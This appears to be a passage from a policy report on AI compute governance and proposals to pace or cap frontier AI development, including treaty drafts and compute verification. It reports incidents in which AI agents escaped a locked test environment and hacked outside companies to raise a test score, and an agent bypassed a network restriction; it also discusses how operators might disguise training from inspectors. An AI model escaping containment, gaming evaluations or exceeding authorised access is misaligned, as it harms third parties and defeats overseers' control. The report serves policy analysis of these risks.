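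A more serious objection is that governments may subsidise machines that users don't need. Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 percent of capacity, and some applicants have asked for ten times the available time. But it is free to use, and free services almost always attract more demand than they can meet. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs Isambard-AI, argues that charging would force out socially valuable projects. A government could keep research free and charge companies for time beyond a modest allowance, which would show how much they value it.

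The question matters more for the gigafactories, because their builders will depend on paying customers. The EU and member states plan to buy computing time in advance to reassure private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as "public money as guaranteed demand". If other customers don't come, taxpayers will have covered part of the investors' risk for little benefit. Releasing public money in stages, as private customers sign contracts, would limit this loss.

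Electricity is a much greater constraint for a gigafactory than for a research machine. Seven sites as large as the cluster that trained Astra would need about two gigawatts, and European investors already face higher energy prices and slower permits than their American competitors. Bristol has secured ten times Isambard-AI's power supply for a possible successor next door. Governments elsewhere would do well to arrange grid connections before ordering chips, which start to lose value on delivery.

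### Credits, joint purchases and negotiated access

Instead of building a computer, a government can give researchers credits to spend on private clouds. This avoids construction delays and lets each project choose suitable chips, but it can cost more for steady use. Britain's Isambard-AI provides about 43 million chip-hours a year at 90 percent use. At the $2.50 to $3.50 an hour used for the Astra estimate, the same time on a private cloud would cost $110 million to $150 million. Two to three years of rental would therefore cost as much as buying the machine, excluding its electricity and staff. Credits suit irregular demand better, but they are less useful in a shortage, when clouds may be sold out.

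Joint purchases help countries that could not fully use or finance a large machine alone. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each pledged €100 million for a smaller gigafactory, but each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Countries that share a machine need an agreement on how to divide computing time, particularly in an emergency, when every member may want it at once. Without one, the host country has a practical advantage because it controls the building and the power supply.

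To give researchers access to the strongest closed models, a government has to negotiate with developers. Britain's new biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. The agreement avoids years of construction and offers capabilities that no British public machine could reproduce. But the companies can control which versions researchers use, and a foreign government could interrupt access. A good agreement would guarantee notice before withdrawal and let researchers publish unfavourable results. A country should also keep enough public compute to continue the most important work on open-weight models if the agreement ends.

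## Proposals to slow AI development or cap its compute

The measures described so far help governments see what developers are building, limit who can build or use it, or protect the people it might harm. Other proposals are meant to slow AI development itself. They range from preparing tools for a slowdown that may never be needed to banning large training runs internationally. Most respond to the concern that AI systems will soon do much of the research that improves AI.

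### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, as thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company and said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

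Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, although he expected progress to still seem fast. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons. The first is that AI systems are getting better at building their successors, which could take progress beyond human understanding and control. The second is an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting site Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

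Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, roughly equal to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government involvement where necessary. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, a step Amodei considers much harder because compliance is difficult to check. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

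Supporters of "pacing" AI development differ widely on what it should involve. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding a model reduces misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't slow automated research, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. It also widens the gap between the company's capabilities and everyone else's.

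Some legislators also want AI companies to act before the law requires it. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to work together. They said that coordinating the pace of development is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why automated research changes the planning problem

Computing power depends on factories, buildings and electricity, which take years to expand. Better algorithms come from researchers and the experiments they run. If AI systems can do the researchers' work, a developer can get more of it done by running more copies of a model on chips it already has.

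Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI systems can replace human AI researchers, a company could run many times more of them than there are leading human researchers today. The resulting progress would come from software, so the pace of chip manufacturing would not limit it directly.

Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose the number of automated researchers that a fixed set of chips can support rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In this simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes longer or shorter than the previous one by a factor of:

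2^((1−r)/r)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9.5 and the third 7.6. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and progress slows down, even though machines do all the research. The model leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which would slow progress in both cases. With r at 1.5, it also implies an unlimited number of doublings within five years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process first.

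Governments have trouble planning for even a temporary acceleration. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. If algorithms improved at ten times their present rate, developers would need a little over six months to match the gains they made between the EU's proposal for the AI Act and its enforcement. Compute thresholds and chip controls would not capture these gains, since the number of operations might not change.

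### What researchers have measured

There is fairly good evidence that AI systems are taking over more of the work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Over the full record, that length has doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled every 89 days, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR has since warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so the trend for the newest models is unclear.

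*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI's ability to do research, most of which comes from Anthropic. Given the same amount of time, Anthropic's models are now much better than people at making model training faster. In an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, they improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in five to seven days. Two researchers are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models. In a simple forecast that extends the trends, METR projects that AI systems will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

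Evidence that this work has accelerated overall progress is weaker. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that progress sped up with its Mythos models. Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. With data up to 1 September 2026, it was still rising by about 14 points a year, as it had since September 2024. Amodei dates the acceleration he describes to roughly summer 2026, which is probably too recent for Epoch AI's index to confirm or rule out.

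Both findings can be right, because automating most of a job does not speed it up as much as one might expect. If AI does a share a of the work and does it s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, research speeds up 3.6-fold. If it does 99 percent, research speeds up 9.2-fold. But if half of the time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, research can at most double in speed, however good the AI researchers are. A company can therefore report rapid automation for a long time before its models improve any faster.

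Experts interpret the same facts differently. Some think full automation and a loss of human control are approaching, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools, according to CSET's report on its July 2025 workshop. One way to narrow the disagreement is to ask people in advance which test results would change their minds. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey that asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 successful general forecasters to predict acceleration and its effects under several hypothetical test results. A government that needs a threshold for action could use the same method with a much larger group.

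### The Institute for Progress plan

Fist, Khan and their coauthors wrote their August report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They accept that automation is advancing but doubt that anyone can yet say how much it will speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. They therefore look for "low-regret" measures that, like DNA screening, would be worth taking even if the danger from AI never appeared.

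Their test has five criteria. A measure should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries, and it should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The 23 resulting measures fall into seven areas.

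| Area | Examples of what the plan recommends |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies publish data on how much research they automate; Congress requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers |
| State capacity | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, with staff placed inside the leading companies |
| Risk management | CAISI guidelines for very rapid growth in capability |
| Verification | A public-private consortium to develop ways of checking how others use their chips |
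| Resilience | Repairs to open-source software; $80 million a year for early detection of new pathogens |
| US lead over China | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines; better protection of model weights |
| Diplomacy | Joint guidelines with China and preparation for verification |

Most of these measures would be useful even without a slowdown. CAISI, for example, already needs the staff to test models for hacking and biological risks, and its budget would be between a twelfth and a sixth of the rough estimate of what it cost to train GPT-6 Astra.

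Pacing would have two steps. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would then encourage it to move chips and people to other work. This could be serving customers and building applications, or making further automation safer by researching how to control models or building defences for society. For instance, a company might move a fifth of its chips from agents that design new models to agents that repair hospital software, while using as much computing power as before.

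This answers the common complaint that slowdowns waste the capacity of the most productive companies. The plan is much less definite about how to make a company comply. It specifies no thresholds, leaves CAISI to write guidelines, and does not propose that the government or the companies commit to them. It also identifies no incentive that would persuade a company to give up its fastest route to a better model. That vagueness is defensible in August 2026, but the guidelines would have to be much firmer by the time a company came near a threshold.

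The part about China meets the criteria least well. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks it could exceed two years in the best case. It estimates that tighter controls on chips and machines would add several months. Stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven more, according to an industry estimate. To reach two years, the controls and better security for model weights would together have to add at least nine months. A longer lead would give American companies more room to be careful and perhaps American diplomats more leverage. It would also give Chinese officials a reason to see talk of risk management as part of an effort to hold China back.

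### A limit on training compute

Several authors have proposed an international limit instead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide moratorium. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre proposed a limit that an international agency could change. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues combined such ideas in what they called a "Compute Pause Button".

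The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that AI much smarter than people would probably escape human control. They want to prevent anyone from building such a system until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

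| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors approve and may monitor; only listed methods |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possibility of an exception |
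| More than 16 H100s, or equivalent, in one cluster | Allowed only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit |

The proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. It would prohibit training above that level, while the existing thresholds add duties for developers. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much compute as the cap would allow. Under the cap, a developer using 2026 methods could still train a new model about as good as GPT-4, and people could keep using the stronger models that already exist.

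The limit on clusters makes the cap practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At 40 percent utilisation, sixteen chips would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a banned run would take unreasonably long on the largest cluster exempt from monitoring. However, one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks is well above the limit, and so is nearly every university supercomputer.

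A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would have to show the technical body all of its code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, before it began. The two countries would form the initial executive council, decide by consensus and each hold a veto. The technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it judged safe. The director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

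Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could begin with sanctions and escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is willing to sign such an agreement today, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

The three proposals differ most in when they would take effect.

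| | Letter and Amodei's essay | Institute for Progress | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to slow | Letter: build the option first. Amodei: now | When a company crosses a risk threshold | As soon as the agreement is in force |
| What slows | The rate at which models improve | The riskiest automated research | All large training runs and related research |
| Who decides | Companies at first, then governments | US government, with advice from industry | United States and China |
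| How long | Until safety work keeps up | Until further automation is safer | Possibly decades |

### How a fixed cap weakens

A fixed international cap would weaken in the same way as the domestic thresholds. If algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year, a run of C operations after t years is worth:

C × gᵗ

operations with the methods available when the cap began. The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, at three rates. The slowest follows from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023. The middle one is the rate that Scher and colleagues use. The Institute for Progress suggests that efficiency may now be improving at least tenfold a year.

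| Growth in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold a year | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold a year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 10-fold a year | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |

At the middle rate, a permitted run after three years is equivalent to a run today that exceeds the EU threshold. At the fastest rate, it is equivalent to a run today with the amount of compute roughly estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

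To keep the same protection, the agency would have to lower the cap at the same rate, as Aguirre's proposal would allow. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. If it fell threefold a year, it would go from sixteen H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to check offices and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

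This is why they would restrict research as well as training. They would have governments ban work on better general-purpose training methods and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They expect the ban to affect only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. A single idea can also reduce the compute needed faster than the average rate. According to one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut it by a factor of about seven.

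The cap alone might slow this erosion. Innovations that work mainly at large scale would help less in a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP than at the frontier, and researchers who cannot run large experiments may discover fewer of them. But the draft restricts only methods that change a model's weights, so developers could still get more from existing models through better prompting or more inference compute.

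### What an agreement would have to verify

A government won't give up an advantage if it suspects its rival is cheating, so inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, whether they are training or running models, and how large each training run is.

| Question | What inspectors could use now | What is still research |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sales records, satellite images, power use, site visits, intelligence | Tamper-resistant location reports from the chips |
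| Training or serving users? | Staff inside the data centre with access to its records | Meters that infer the type of work from power use; secure reports from the chips |
| How large is the run? | Reviews of the developer's code, data and logs | Automatic reruns of small samples; cryptographic proofs; AI inspectors |

Finding chips is the most developed part of these proposals, because inspectors could use the same registries and timing checks as chip export controls. The difficulty is finding undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues insist on locating chips already in use as well as tracking new ones, because the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, however small a share of the total they become.

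Training can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. In conventional pre-training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange data constantly, which leaves a recognisable pattern in their power use, while serving customers produces a less regular one. Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts, just as it generates responses for customers. Someone reading a meter outside the chips might therefore mistake one for the other, and an operator could try to disguise the pattern.

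To measure a run, an inspector could repeat a small part of the work and see whether the result matches the operator's claim. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s declares that it only serves customers. Diverting 324 of them at 40 percent utilisation would be enough for a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is a share f of 0.32 percent. If an inspector makes n random checks, the chance of finding at least one diverted chip is:

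1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

About 920 checks, or roughly ten a day over the 90 days, give a 95 percent chance. An automated system could manage that easily if every check were reliable and the operator couldn't predict or fake it, but engineers have not yet met those conditions. They also need to run the checks without exposing customers' data or a company's trade secrets. One idea is to let an AI system that both sides trust examine the records, report only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then erase its memory.

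The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on these technical methods. It proposes a consortium to fund prototypes, shared hardware for testing and a complete demonstration data centre. It also suggests a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others who cheat. A good test cluster would cost perhaps tens of millions of dollars, which a government could afford. Without better methods, a government that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on large-scale inspections or close data centres altogether.

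Detection also has to leave other countries time to respond. If a country expelled the inspectors from its 100,000-chip site and began training, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and could perform more than 300 times that in 90 days. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to dismantle their chips, which would extend the warning time to years. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still benefit from existing AI, and their plan therefore relies on other countries reacting quickly.

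### Arguments against slowing down, and the replies

A slowdown would delay any benefits the next models might bring. Amodei takes this seriously, since he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But he argues that progress can slow and still be fast by any ordinary standard. The Institute for Progress makes a similar point, and would direct resources towards applications. These answers work for a brief or partial slowdown, but MIRI's cap could last for decades. Its exceptions would preserve medical tools like today's, though probably not discoveries that require a much stronger general-purpose model.

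One objection is that rivals may not comply. Each company does better by continuing whether or not the others stop, even if all would prefer that everyone stopped, and countries face the same dilemma. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is close to the measured lags of open-weight models behind the frontier. The objection is very strong against a long unilateral pause but weaker against a pause of a few weeks. It does not apply to work on verification, which would let rivals trust one another.

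Critics also suspect the leading companies of trying to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. He accepts that competition encourages recklessness, but doubts that the industry should police itself. A private agreement among the leaders to limit progress would also be hard to distinguish from a cartel. This is a good argument against leaving Amodei's second step to companies, but a much weaker one against a public rule that applies to every developer above a given level and uses evaluators the companies cannot choose.

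Some people fear governments more than AI companies. Under MIRI's draft, governments would record where chips are, inspect private code and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because the few people who controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten, would have unprecedented power. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept certain and immediate surveillance to prevent this. The more modest tools in the Institute for Progress plan would be easier to accept, particularly if a meter revealed only whether a site was training a large model.

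The deepest disagreement is about the risk itself. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents apparently thought it less likely. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance would be intolerable in any other field, and that waiting is risky because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

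That reasoning is a stronger argument for preparing to stop than for stopping now. The probability comes from opinion surveys, and the evidence that automated research is accelerating AI remains mixed. A decades-long cap would also be very hard to reverse if the fears proved exaggerated. The case for stopping now would become much stronger if independent tests showed AI systems improving their successors at an increasing rate, or if developers repeatedly lost control of their models.

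### Company pauses, talks with China and the new Congress

Developers had begun to pause some work before Amodei published his essay. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

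A longer pause came after an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then stopped all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

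These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while, although two weeks is more than a quarter of the average time between changes in the lead. They also show the limits of voluntary action, since each pause came after an incident rather than at a threshold set beforehand, and the company alone decided when it was safe to continue. Outside evaluators with the access Amodei proposes could at least tell the public whether the stated reasons for resuming were sound.

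The two governments are talking about AI, but not about slowing it down. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Institute for Progress had hoped the talks would cover guidelines for automated research and methods of verification. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. An incident channel is still useful, because officials who have exchanged facts about a runaway agent will find it easier to discuss how to prevent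 the next one.

Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He treats five elements as the minimum for an effective law, opposes a broad federal override of state rules, and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards his principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei assumes careful management can make the risks very small, and argues that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate.

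The new Democratic Congress, which convenes in January 2027, could revive the FRONTIER Act. The bill's power to suspend a dangerous model would be the closest thing in American law to a pause, though it would apply to only one company at a time. Congress may also face demands for a moratorium on data centres, a cruder way to slow AI. According to the Institute for Progress, most Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, fourteen states are considering moratoriums and several senators have proposed federal ones. A moratorium would restrict hospitals and small companies as well as frontier developers, and would do little to stop automated research on chips already running. Funding for verification would be a better use of the same political pressure, and the location tracking in the pending defence bill could be the first component.
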